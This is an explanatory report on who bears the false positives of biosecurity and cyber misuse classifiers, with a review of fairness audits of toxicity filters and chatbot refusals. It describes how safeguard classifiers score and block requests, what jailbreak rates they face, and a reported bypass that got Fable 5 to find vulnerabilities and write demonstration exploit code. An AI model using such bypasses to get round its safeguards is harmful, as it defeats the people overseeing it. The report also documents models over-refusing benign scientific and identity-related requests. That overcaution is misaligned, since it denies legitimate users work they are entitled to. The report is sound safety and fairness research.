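# Who Bears the False Positives of Biosecurity and Cyber Misuse Classifiers

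## Misuse classifiers and the question of who bears their errors

A school student asks Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's AI model, how natural selection works. A virologist asks it which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognize. Both have honest reasons for asking, but the automated filter that screens their questions blocks ones like the virologist's far more often.

The filter is a misuse classifier, an automated system that reads requests or answers and flags those that could help someone cause catastrophic harm, here with a biological weapon or a serious cyberattack. A flag can lead to a refusal, but on Fable 5.1 it usually leads to a fallback, in which a less capable model answers instead. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), an update in August cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%, mostly on everyday health and classroom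 questions, while virology still triggers them. The anonymous *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test of the broader classifier that Anthropic used at launch, before the update, found that it blocked all 15 high-school biology questions and 11 of 15 in virology. The retraining therefore mainly helped students and left virologists roughly where they were, a difference that the 85% figure alone doesn't show.

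### What the classifier does, and what the model does itself

Developers put classifiers around biology and cybersecurity because they think a capable model could contribute most to mass harm in those areas. Anthropic assesses that its own model, Fable 5, could give a malicious actor biological capabilities that the person could not find elsewhere. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI rates its own model "Critical" in cybersecurity, saying that with the right tools, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without anyone guiding each step.

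Both fields are also dual-use, meaning that the same knowledge or work can serve beneficial or harmful ends. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it is meant to stop. A penetration tester, hired by a company to attack its systems and report the weak points, does much of what a criminal would do. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, the model may look for software vulnerabilities, but requests for penetration testing or working exploits go to a less capable model.

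A classifier that sees only text is poorly equipped to make such distinctions. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) uses the virologist's question above to show that the harm in a request can depend entirely on who is asking and why. A user can explain in the chat that she works in a vaccine lab, but an attacker can make the same claim.

Anthropic has published the most detail on how such a system works. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes two classifiers trained on example requests and answers written by a language model. The examples were based on a list of plain-language rules that named harmful topics, such as purifying restricted chemicals, and harmless ones, such as explaining high-school chemistry. One classifier scores the request, and the other rescores the answer as each word fragment is written, so that the system can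 cut the answer off if the score gets too high.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later design that judges each answer together with the question that prompted it. In the first of two stages, a screen that uses little compute checks every exchange and forwards suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute and makes the decision. In one version, the screen forwarded about a tenth of all traffic, but the great majority of those users never noticed because the second stage let their exchanges through.

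A misuse classifier is a separate program from the model, and it can block a request that the model was about to answer. Developers also train the model itself to decline dangerous requests, which it does in its own reply, based on its own reading of the conversation. Developers want both because people can fairly easily persuade a model to ignore its training. In automated tests by Sharma and colleagues, a model with only its safety training blocked 14% of jailbreak attempts (prompts designed to get around safeguards), and adding classifiers raised that to 95%.

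Anyone counting errors has to separate the classifiers' blocks from the model's own refusals, even if the person blocked may not care which layer was responsible. Sharma and colleagues ran 1,000 ordinary chemistry queries through their system. The model refused 3.6% of them and the classifiers blocked a further 3.4%, so an audit of the classifiers alone would have missed about half of the refusals. Benchmarks differ in whether they make this distinction. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (2026), a set of 107 biology tasks, separates blocks by the provider's filter from refusals by the model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses a biosecurity benchmark of 542 prompts, counts a block by the provider's safety system as a refusal. OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on Astra with the production classifiers switched off and warns that the results cover only one layer of protection.

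### Four outcomes and two error rates

A request is benign or harmful, and the classifier flags it or lets it pass, so there are four possible outcomes. The counts below are invented.

| | Benign requests | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 400 (false positives) | 90 (correct flags) |
| Passed | 99,600 (correct passes) | 10 (false negatives) |
| Total | 100,000 | 100 |

A false positive is a benign request that the classifier flags. The false-positive rate is the share of benign requests flagged, here 400 / 100,000, or 0.4%. A false negative, also called a missed detection, is a harmful request that the classifier lets through. The false-negative rate is the share of harmful requests missed, here 10 / 100, or 10%. Each rate uses only its own column of the table.

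In the top row, 400 of the 490 flags (82%) are on benign requests, even though the false-positive rate is under half a percent. Because harmful requests are rare, most of a classifier's flags can fall on people making benign requests even when it is quite accurate.

The overall refusal rate is the easiest figure for a developer to get from its traffic, but it mixes the two columns. Two models can refuse equally often even if one refuses dangerous requests and the other refuses coursework. For this reason, *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of 19 leading models on biological research prompts, also uses Youden's J, a standard index equal to the share of harmful cases caught minus the false-positive rate. In the invented example, J is 90% minus 0.4%, or 89.6 points. A classifier that flagged requests at random would score about zero, however many it flagged.

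The classifier gives each request a score and flags those above a threshold, which someone has to choose. If the developer in the example raises the threshold, false positives might fall from 400 to 200 while missed attacks rise from 10 to 20. Lowering it does the reverse. Changing the threshold can't reduce both kinds of error at once. To do that, the developer needs a classifier that better distinguishes attacks from legitimate requests.

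Sharma and colleagues tuned their first prototype to withstand attack, and it refused about 44% of traffic on Anthropic's Claude.ai service. For a later version, they set ceilings on wrongful blocks and then picked the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those ceilings. On one public collection of multi-turn chats, for instance, refusals could rise by at most half a percentage point. The procedure is sensible, but the ceilings applied to whole collections of chats and set no separate limit on how often the system could block chemists.

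Some false positives are deliberate. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company sets its cyber classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so that fewer harmful ones get through.

### What an average hides

Disaggregated error analysis means reporting a system's error rates separately for each group of users or kind of request instead of as one average. The practice is standard in fairness research. *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems* (Barocas, Guo and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the need for it with a test set of 90 examples from group A and 10 from group B. A system that gets every A example right and every B example wrong is 90% accurate overall but useless to everyone in group B.

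The invented classifier from the table can fail in the same way. Suppose 1,000 of its 100,000 benign requests come from virologists, and 300 of its 400 false positives are among those requests. The false-positive rate is then 30% for virologists and about 0.1% for everyone else. The average is still 0.4%, so a developer who looked only at that figure would think the classifier was working well.

Real figures follow a similar pattern. On a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, the later classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points. On the chemistry queries, the increase was the 3.4% already mentioned, about nine times as much. The classifiers also wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad test of school and college subjects, and 26% of those in GPQA, a much harder graduate-level test.

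This evidence is limited. The system dates from early 2025 and targeted only chemical weapons, and the test used exam questions rather than real traffic. It also compared kinds of question rather than kinds of people, though people with chemistry training probably ask most of the graduate-level questions. Sharma and colleagues attributed the 26% to classifiers too weak to follow difficult chemistry, and found that larger ones generally did better without losing robustness.

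The averages have since fallen. Cunningham and colleagues report that their system flags 0.05% of production traffic, or one exchange in 2,000. That is an improvement for users as a whole, but a small profession could still be flagged at almost any rate. If virologists sent one exchange in 4,000, a classifier could flag all of their exchanges, and those flags would make up only half of the 0.05%.

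A breakdown by kind of question won't always be enough, because treatment can also depend on the account. OpenAI trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users it has flagged as potentially high risk. Two people can therefore send the same request and get different answers, and only a breakdown by user would show whether the stricter treatment falls on the right people.

### Measuring, publishing and equalizing

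People who call for fairness audits of misuse classifiers may want any of three things, and much of the disagreement comes from confusing them with one another.

Measuring means calculating error rates by group. A developer can do this privately and without changing the threshold, so it lets no additional attacks through. It does require deciding which groups to compare and having a way to identify their members. Measuring also doesn't commit the developer to any particular conclusion. A developer could find a 30% false-positive rate for virologists and decide that the danger justifies it.

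Publishing the rates lets people outside the company see them, whereas at present they mostly have to take the developer's word. Developers now compete on claims of fewer false refusals, and *RefusalBench* notes that for scientific tasks these claims rest on no shared evidence base. Barocas and colleagues observed in 2021 that companies did not usually disclose evaluations of this kind, and that outsiders had carried out many of the best-known ones. Disclosure can change behaviour. Their main example is Gender Shades, which found that three commercial systems for guessing a person's gender from a photograph made more errors on women with darker skin. Follow-up work found that the publicity got the companies to address the gap. Unlike with face classifiers, however, adversaries can read a misuse classifier's published results to learn what gets through.

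Equalizing means changing the system until the groups' error rates match, and it is the only one of the three that directly alters what gets blocked. The invented classifier's error rates would match if it wrongly flagged 30% of everyone's requests, but that wouldn't help virologists. People usually want the virologists' rate to fall from 30% towards 0.1%. With the same classifier, that requires a higher threshold for flagging requests that look like virology, including those a would-be bioweapon maker would send.

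The safety objections to equalizing error rates have so far given no reason not to measure them. Measuring and publishing error rates also doesn't commit a developer to equalizing them.

### Why the question is disputed

Fairness researchers ask who is harmed when a system makes mistakes. They distrust averages because a system can do very badly on groups that supply little of the data without changing the average much. They have studied this problem in face recognition, medical risk scores and filters that remove toxic comments online. They would recognize it in a misuse classifier that blocks a vaccine researcher every day while no one else notices.

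Safety teams worry about missing an attack. Anthropic accepted a large number of wrongful blocks at Fable 5's launch because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. On that reasoning, missing one harmful request may be worse than wrongly blocking many thousands of legitimate ones. Safety teams also have reason to expect uneven error rates across users, because a virologist's legitimate questions resemble an attacker's far more closely than a student's do.

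## How audits of toxicity classifiers and chatbot refusals work

Fairness researchers developed their audits on face-analysis software and filters for abusive online comments, and later applied them to chatbots. Of these systems, the comment filters are the most similar to misuse classifiers. A toxicity classifier gives each comment a score, and a website can hide or hold back comments that score above a threshold. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a conversation.

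### The steps of an audit

Suppose a newspaper filters its readers' comments and wants to know whether the filter wrongly blocks some people more than others. The auditors first decide whether to group the comments by who wrote them or by whom they mention. A filter might treat gay readers' comments about football like everyone else's and still flag any comment containing the word "gay". Grouping by author might then show a much smaller gap than grouping by the people mentioned.

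The auditors then collect harmless and toxic comments for each group so they can calculate both error rates. They can write the comments from templates and change only the group's name, which isolates the effect of the name but produces artificial sentences. Or they can sample real comments, which are more varied, and pay people to label them, though the labellers will make some mistakes.

Next, the auditors run the filter at the threshold the newspaper uses. Borkan and colleagues warn that the choice of threshold can change the results drastically, so a gap measured at another threshold may be a poor guide to how often the filter blocks real readers.

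Auditors then compare false-positive rates across groups, allowing for chance. If the filter flags 10 of 100 harmless comments about one group, its false-positive rate for that group is 10%. With so few comments, the 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true rates that fit the result) runs from about 6% to 17%. A group with 5 flags in 100 might have a true rate just as high.

Comparing many groups introduces another source of error. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) show in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* that the measured gap between the best- and worst-served groups is too large even when a system serves all groups equally well. An auditor who compares the two extremes is selecting the groups whose results chance has pushed furthest apart. If ten groups each had 100 harmless comments and a true false-positive rate of 5%, chance alone would typically produce a gap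 of six or seven percentage points.

Finally, auditors look for the cause, often by changing one thing at a time. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) gives a simple example in which toxicity classifiers scored "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as nontoxic. Because the sentences differ by only one word, that word must explain the difference in scores.

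### Words that stand in for harm

In Gender Shades, the 2018 audit described earlier, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial face-analysis systems on groups defined by both skin colour and gender. An average for all women, or for everyone with darker skin, would have hidden part of the problem.

The same year, Dixon, Li and colleagues at Jigsaw, a Google unit, audited text classifiers in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*. They used comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, which people had labelled for toxicity, and a synthetic test set of about 77,000 simple sentences built from templates and 50 identity terms, such as "gay" and "Muslim". Half the sentences were clearly toxic and half clearly harmless, whichever term they contained. According to the survey *Handling Bias in Toxic Speech Detection* (2022), the paper also introduced two metrics,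 the false positive equality difference and the false negative equality difference, which measure how unevenly each kind of error is spread across the terms.

Dixon and colleagues traced the bias to imbalanced training data. Certain identity words appeared disproportionately often in abusive comments, so classifiers learned to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. A later Jigsaw dataset had a similar imbalance. About 8% of all its comments were toxic, but 28% of those mentioning homosexuality were. A classifier that raises its score whenever the topic comes up will make better guesses on average, but it will also raise the scores of the 72% of comments on the topic that are harmless.

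More harmless examples of a word can break its association with toxicity. Sabadin and colleagues cite HateCheck, a public set of test sentences in which the same word appears in an attack and in a harmless remark. Four classifiers correctly labeled only about 18% to 40% of the harmless uses of reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use among themselves), but almost all of the harmless swearing. Sabadin and colleagues attribute the difference to training data that contains plenty of harmless swearing and very little friendly use of slurs.

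### Comparing scores instead of flags

A false-positive rate describes a classifier at a single threshold. Borkan and colleagues, who included several of the 2018 team, wanted to examine a classifier's scores across all thresholds. They built on a standard measure called AUC, the area under the curve that plots correct flags against false positives as the threshold changes. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that some threshold separates the two groups perfectly, and random scores would give 0.5.

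Their method divides the test data into four parts. Let G⁺ be the toxic comments that mention a group and G⁻ the harmless ones. Let B⁺ and B⁻ be the toxic and harmless comments in the rest of the data, which they call the background. They then calculate three AUCs for each group, where "positive" means toxic:

| Metric | Definition | What a low value means |
|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | P(score of G⁺ > score of G⁻) | The classifier can't tell toxic from harmless comments about the group |
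| Background positive, subgroup negative (BPSN) AUC | P(score of B⁺ > score of G⁻) | Harmless comments about the group score above toxic ones elsewhere, so false positives are likely |
| Background negative, subgroup positive (BNSP) AUC | P(score of G⁺ > score of B⁻) | Toxic comments about the group score below harmless ones elsewhere, so false negatives are likely |

An invented example shows why one metric isn't enough. Suppose harmless background comments all score 0.1 and toxic ones 0.6, while harmless comments about the group score 0.7 and toxic ones 0.9. The subgroup AUC is 1, because the classifier ranks comments about the group correctly, but the BPSN AUC is 0, because every harmless comment about the group scores higher than every toxic background comment. Any threshold low enough to catch the toxic background comments will also flag every comment about the group.

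These measures can therefore help a developer choose a remedy. In the invented case, a separate threshold of 0.8 for comments about the group would remove every error. If the subgroup AUC were low, no threshold would fix the errors, and the developer would need a classifier that was better at separating toxic comments about the group from harmless ones.

Borkan and colleagues tried the metrics on two versions of Perspective API, Jigsaw's public toxicity-scoring service. On the template sentences, the first version had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 for "homosexual" but a BPSN AUC of 0.43, meaning that a harmless sentence with that word scored as more toxic than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. The BPSN AUC was 0.57 for "gay" and 0.67 for "lesbian". Jigsaw then added harmless comments containing such words to the training data, and in the later version the three BPSN AUCs rose to 0.91,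 0.84 and 0.98.

The results were less impressive on real comments. The researchers collected 1.8 million of them and had people mark the identities mentioned in 450,000. The later version did better on short comments, where Jigsaw had added most of the new examples. Across comments of all lengths, it changed much less. Scores for comments about Black and Asian people, for whom Jigsaw had added no harmless examples, didn't improve even on short comments. A developer that corrects its classifier only for the words on its test list can leave much of the problem in place.

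### Annotators who misread a dialect

All of this assumes that the labels are right. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2019), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined tweets in African American English and found that the labels in widely used datasets linked features of the dialect to toxicity. Models trained on that data were up to twice as likely to label tweets in the dialect offensive, according to a summary by Sabadin and colleagues. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false-positive rate as high as 46% for the dialect from the same work.

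In an experiment, Sap's team also found that annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when told which dialect it was probably in. The words hadn't changed, so some of the original labels must have reflected the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect.

*Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found the same pattern in five datasets of labelled tweets. Classifiers trained on each dataset predicted abuse at substantially higher rates in African American English than in Standard American English. Annotators' ratings vary with their beliefs as well as their knowledge. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. Perspective's scores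 for anti-Black language matched those annotators' ratings better than other annotators' ratings.

Mislabelling is harder to find than a skewed word count because it can corrupt the audit as well as the classifier. If the same annotators label the training and test data, the audit will count a wrongly flagged tweet as a correct flag and understate the false-positive rate. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* notes that a model can learn a false association between the dialect and abuse even from perfect annotations.

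Also in 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed Model Cards, documents to accompany trained models, and encouraged developers to report results by subgroup in them. Many developers now publish Model Cards or something similar, but this hasn't made fairness results easy to compare. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026) find in *Position* that such disclosure remains optional and often amounts to a few benchmark scores or a short discussion. Their examples include OpenAI's GPT-5 report, which mentions a test on one set of bias questions, and DeepSeek's report on its third model, which says little or nothing about bias.

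### When a chatbot knows who is asking

What a chatbot is told about a user can affect which requests it refuses. Li, Chen and Saphra (*ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, 2024) tested this on GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT at the time. They began each conversation with a short introduction from an invented user, giving an age, gender, ethnicity, political outlook or favourite American football team. Then they made a request that the model refused only some of the time, such as how people cheat on tests. They repeated this more than 225,000 times and used another model, GPT-4o, to identify the refusals.

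Politics made the largest difference. GPT-3.5 refused requests to argue a conservative position 76% of the time when users had introduced themselves as liberal and 44% of the time when they were conservative. It refused requests to argue a liberal position 40% of the time for liberals and 68% for conservatives. It also refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers more often than fans of the Philadelphia Eagles on every kind of request.

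The experiment's requests for illegal or restricted information are the most relevant to misuse classifiers. GPT-3.5 refused these more often for young, female and Asian-American users than for older users, men and users of other ethnicities. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on political requests. ChatGPT wrote the introductions in sets of five, and when Li and colleagues compared two sets for the same ethnic group, refusals differed significantly between the sets for restricted information but not for political requests. Some of the apparent effect of ethnicity or gender on restricted information could therefore come from accidental biographical details in a handful of introductions.

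The experiment also covers only one model, now long out of date, and real users rarely begin with five sentences about themselves. But it does show that a system can treat identical requests differently because of harmless facts about the user, and an audit would miss this if its requests included no personal details.

### When the request is about a group

Other audits keep the user anonymous and vary the group that the request mentions. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) used 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why members of some group shouldn't hold important jobs in technology. It filled in each template with 41 groups, one at a time, and sent the resulting 32,800 prompts to GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

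All the models refused some groups' versions of the requests more often than others. Among religions, they refused requests attacking Jews and Muslims most often and those attacking Taoists least often. Among nationalities, requests attacking Mexicans were consistently among the most refused, while those attacking Americans, Canadians and the French were among the least. The differences were statistically significant for every model and every kind of identity except gender in GPT-4o.

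Since every prompt was harmful, none of these refusals was a false positive. A low refusal rate for a group meant that the model more often wrote an attack on it. The study therefore measures who gets less protection, not whose legitimate requests the models block. Khorramrouz and Levy also combined identities, as Gender Shades had. Adding a transgender identity to a nationality or religion that drew few refusals often raised the refusal rate sharply.

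*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, May 2026) measured both kinds of error. The audit tested 21 publicly downloadable models on four existing sets of benign and harmful prompts, and used two of those models to judge more than 7 million answers. Its over-refusal rate is the share of benign prompts that a model refuses, which corresponds to the false-positive rate. Its harmful compliance rate is the share of harmful prompts that draw an unsafe answer, which roughly corresponds to the false-negative rate.

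Across the models, the two rates had almost no relationship (a correlation of −0.03). On OR-Bench, a set of prompts that mostly sound more dangerous than they are, four models show the range:

| Model | Benign prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |

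Airavata refused two-fifths of the benign prompts and was still much less safe than Qwen. This is compatible with the trade-off from moving one classifier's threshold, because these are different models, and some distinguish harmful from harmless requests far better than others.

Before comparing groups, Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for an easy mistake. Suppose a model refuses 5% of benign prompts and 80% of harmful ones, whichever group they mention. If 20% of the prompts about group A are harmful and 60% of those about group B, the model will refuse 20% of the prompts about A and 50% of those about B, although it treats the groups identically. The correction calculates each group's refusal rate separately for benign and harmful prompts, then weights both by their share of the whole test set:

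adjusted refusal rate for group C = P(refusal | C, benign) × P(benign) + P(refusal | C, harmful) × P(harmful)

If 40% of the whole set is harmful, the adjusted rate is 35% for both groups. In the actual audit, the correction was at most 1.16 percentage points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 for Teuken, a European model.

Some false positives were linked to identity words. Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.3% of benign prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latinos. A related model, Llama-3-8B, refused a message that only expressed pride in being Jewish. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar problem in questions where group differences can matter, such as how common a disease is among people of different ancestry. Llama-3-8B refused 34.3% of 280 such questions from medicine, law, policy and education. After retraining on examples that explained when group differences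 were relevant, it refused 3.0%.

The evidence on missed harms is weaker. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. Their most striking figure is that Airavata gave unsafe answers to 9% of prompts about mental disability. The gaps were tiny in stronger models such as Llama-3.1-8B, which gave unsafe answers to 0.20% of prompts about women and 0.04% of prompts about Muslims. The two judges differed by much more than that on the same model's overall rate, which one put at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. They agreed almost perfectly about which benign prompts the models had refused. Deciding whether a hedged answer is harmful takes more judgement than recognizing a refusal.

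An audit that reports only false positives, the easier error to measure, can make a system look fairest in a language it understands badly. Sabadin and colleagues, two of whom work for the online-safety company Tuteliq, found this when they tested five open systems in eleven languages. A system that recognizes little in a language may flag little of anything, including abuse.

### Refusals as an outcome

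Audits can also miss refusals entirely, because many fairness tests check a chatbot's answers for stereotypes or inaccuracies and drop the conversations in which it didn't answer. Vladimirova and colleagues argue in an August 2026 position paper that auditors should count refusals as a fairness outcome, because refusals determine who gets information. If a chatbot answered 95 of 100 medical questions from one group and 60 of 100 from another, and its answers were equally accurate, an audit of the answers alone would find no difference between the groups.

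One paper proposes that developers publish "Fairness Cards", which would state how the auditors defined a refusal, whether they kept refusals in the results and how often refusals occurred for each group. The cards would also list the prompts and settings, since these can determine an audit's result. In the paper's own test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B wrote about Christian and Muslim men and women. The rate of stereotyped words exceeded 5% for every group when the model continued a story, but stayed below 5% for every group when it wrote a personnel memo.

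That test concerned stereotypes. Vladimirova and colleagues rely on earlier work, mainly Khorramrouz and Levy's, for the claim that refusals differ by group, but their argument for counting refusals doesn't depend on the size of those differences.

### What carries over to misuse classifiers

Most of this procedure also works for biology classifiers. An auditor can choose kinds of work, collect benign and harmful requests for each, run the deployed system and compare refusal rates with confidence intervals. The auditor would also need to correct for harmful prompts, because if a test set has more dangerous requests in virology than in ecology, a higher overall refusal rate in virology doesn't show that the classifier wrongly refuses virologists more often.

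The two causes probably have counterparts in biosecurity classifiers too. If a pathogen's name appears mostly in the harmful training examples, a classifier could learn to treat the name as a sign of harm, as toxicity classifiers did with "gay". Annotators who don't know laboratory language might mark a routine procedure as dangerous, just as other annotators misread a dialect. The subgroup metrics would help show what needs fixing. A low BPSN AUC for virology with a high subgroup AUC would mean the classifier ranks harmful virology requests above harmless ones but scores both too high. A low subgroup AUC would mean it lacks the subject knowledge to tell them apart, which is how Sharma and colleagues explained their system's errors on graduate-level chemistry.

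Harmful examples are harder to get. Jigsaw's dataset contained over 140,000 real toxic comments, 8% of the total. Real attempts to build a biological weapon are so rare that auditors have to write most of their test attacks. If a classifier catches all 300 attacks in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 1%, and auditors would need another 300 for each group they wanted to check. They would also have to assume that real attackers write like the people who wrote the test.

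Davidson and colleagues point out that when a toxicity filter misses abuse, the victims often belong to the same groups whose harmless comments it wrongly flags. Raising the threshold for one dialect therefore leaves its speakers somewhat less protected from abuse. Raising a biosecurity classifier's threshold for virology, however, would help virologists while exposing everyone to the added risk, so equal error rates are harder to justify there on fairness grounds alone.

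The main difference between toxicity and misuse is that misuse depends more on intent. Annotators can usually judge whether a comment is toxic by reading it, especially if they know the dialect. Some other online harms also depend on intent. Sabadin and colleagues give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", which could come from an adult grooming a 13-year-old or from an older sister planning a surprise present. They know of no public dataset that pairs harmful and harmless uses of the same message for grooming, coercion or scams.

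In biology and cybersecurity, the same request is commonly benign from one sender and harmful from another, so an annotator who sees only the text often can't label it reliably. Tests that change one detail at a time are also weaker evidence of error. A filter that flags "Some people are gay" and passes "Some people are straight" has made a mistake, but one that blocks a request from an anonymous account and allows the same words from a verified vaccine researcher may be working as its developer intended.

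## How a safeguard comes to block a legitimate request

If a nurse had asked Claude Fable 5 a harmless question about a patient's abnormal liver test on June 9, 2026, the day the model came out, the answer would probably have come from Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. Anthropic had set Fable 5 to fall back to Opus 4.8 for most requests related to biology and chemistry. By mid-August, Fable 5 would probably have answered the same question itself, because Anthropic had rewritten the rules for its biology classifier and retrained it.

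### From written rules to a score

Anthropic trains its classifier on examples based on a set of rules it calls a constitution. The classifier may flag a harmless question because the rules prohibit it. It may also flag a question the rules allow, if the training examples include too few like it for the classifier to learn to distinguish it from a harmful one.

At launch, the rules were the main reason classifiers blocked legitimate requests. Classifiers on earlier Claude models had blocked only a narrow selection of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic expanded that selection because it worried that well-resourced groups would seek help with risky research, and because its models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, models of Fable 5's class outperformed software built for work on proteins at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's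 outer shell. That virus is commonly used to carry gene therapies, but the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

Anthropic said that making the safeguard more precise would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months, so it launched the model with almost all biology requests blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that during launch week, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to a weaker model. Within days, the same question got a normal answer.

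The training examples matter more in cybersecurity, where Anthropic never meant to block the whole field. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the model's September successor, reports that the company trained its cyber classifiers on a collection of harmful exchanges, versions of them that imitated jailbreaks, and attacks generated by automated testers. The company gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works on its own, since these allow the most widespread abuse. That choice is reasonable, but it could also teach a classifier to treat long technical sessions in general as signs of misuse, much as toxicity classifiers learned to treat the word "gay" as a sign of toxicity.

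The cyber system has two stages, like the 2026 design described earlier. The first stage examines the model's internal activity and passes any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity to the second. A security analyst's requests will reach the second stage all day, so the analyst has many more chances to run into its mistakes than someone asking for a poem, whose requests will rarely get that far.

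### The safety margin

The safeguard blocks a request when the classifier's score exceeds a threshold. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and most of the requests that Anthropic wants to block score above 0.8, but a few attackers disguise theirs well enough to score 0.6. Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 would catch the disguised requests, but it would also block every harmless request that scores between 0.5 and 0.8. Anthropic calls this extra band the safety margin. The probably benign requests mentioned earlier, which the company blocks on purpose, fall in this band.

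Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5's cyber classifiers much larger than in any earlier launch. The margin also helps protect against jailbreaks, because a trick that lowers a request's score slightly may unblock only requests inside the margin, which are unlikely to do much harm.

Anthropic put one early bypass of Fable 5 in this category, but closing it still had a downside for ordinary users. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to prompt the model into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code to demonstrate an attack. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone.

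Fable 5 returned on July 1 with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic said several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Programmers who had nothing to do with the report therefore faced more false positives because of a bypass that gave attackers little they couldn't get from other models.

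### What happens after a flag

Opus 4.8 could probably have interpreted the liver test, in which case the nurse would have lost little in June. Other users could lose more, because a flag's effect depended on the software they used. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, a flag in Anthropic's own apps sent the request to Opus 4.8. Customers who used the API, the interface for connecting the model to their own software, got a refusal instead unless they had turned on a fallback. A hospital that had built its own tool on Fable 5 without turning on a fallback could have received no answer.

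A flag can also interrupt a longer task. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that some users' sessions had stopped partway through benign work. When Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on OSWorld 2.0, a computer-use benchmark, the model scored zero on every task where a safeguard intervened.

Fallback most affects people who need the abilities that the classifier guards. Anthropic's cyber classifiers fired so consistently in its capability tests that it considers Fable 5.1 nearly identical to Opus 4.8, the fallback model, on cyber tasks. The underlying model wrote complete exploits for Firefox flaws in 245 of 250 trials when Anthropic ran it without safeguards. Opus 5, which is newer than Opus 4.8, managed 131. A penetration tester who pays for Fable 5.1 therefore gets a much weaker model for writing exploits.

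OpenAI took a similar approach with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, but a flag could affect a person's whole account. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, classifiers screened for signs of suspicious cyber activity and sent high-risk traffic to an older model, GPT-5.2. Affected users could regain access by verifying their identity.

Suppose a developer sends 200 requests a day and two of them look suspicious. A system that judges each request separately reroutes only those two to a less capable model, while one that judges the account may reroute everything that follows, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected rerouting to affect only a very small portion of traffic, but with account-level checks, that portion could include everything sent by a few unlucky people. The company planned to switch to request-level checks in most cases, partly because it recognized that verification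 wouldn't suit everyone.

Users could report a mistaken reroute only if they noticed it. At first, reroute notices appeared only in a test version of OpenAI's command-line tool, though API logs also showed which model had answered. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded fallbacks in a separate log event, not in the answer itself. Complaints will therefore undercount false positives, especially among people who don't check logs.

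### Who gained from the August rewrite

Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the biology constitution and describing benign uses in more detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its own tests, biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85%.

Clinicians, students and people with everyday health questions benefited. Requests involving virology, toxicology or molecular design still went to a weaker model, which by then was Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development."

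Judging by the 85% figure, dual-use requests made up at most about 15% of the fallbacks under the old classifier, assuming that all such requests still fall back and that the mix of questions has not changed. Anthropic could therefore achieve most of the possible reduction without changing anything for researchers.

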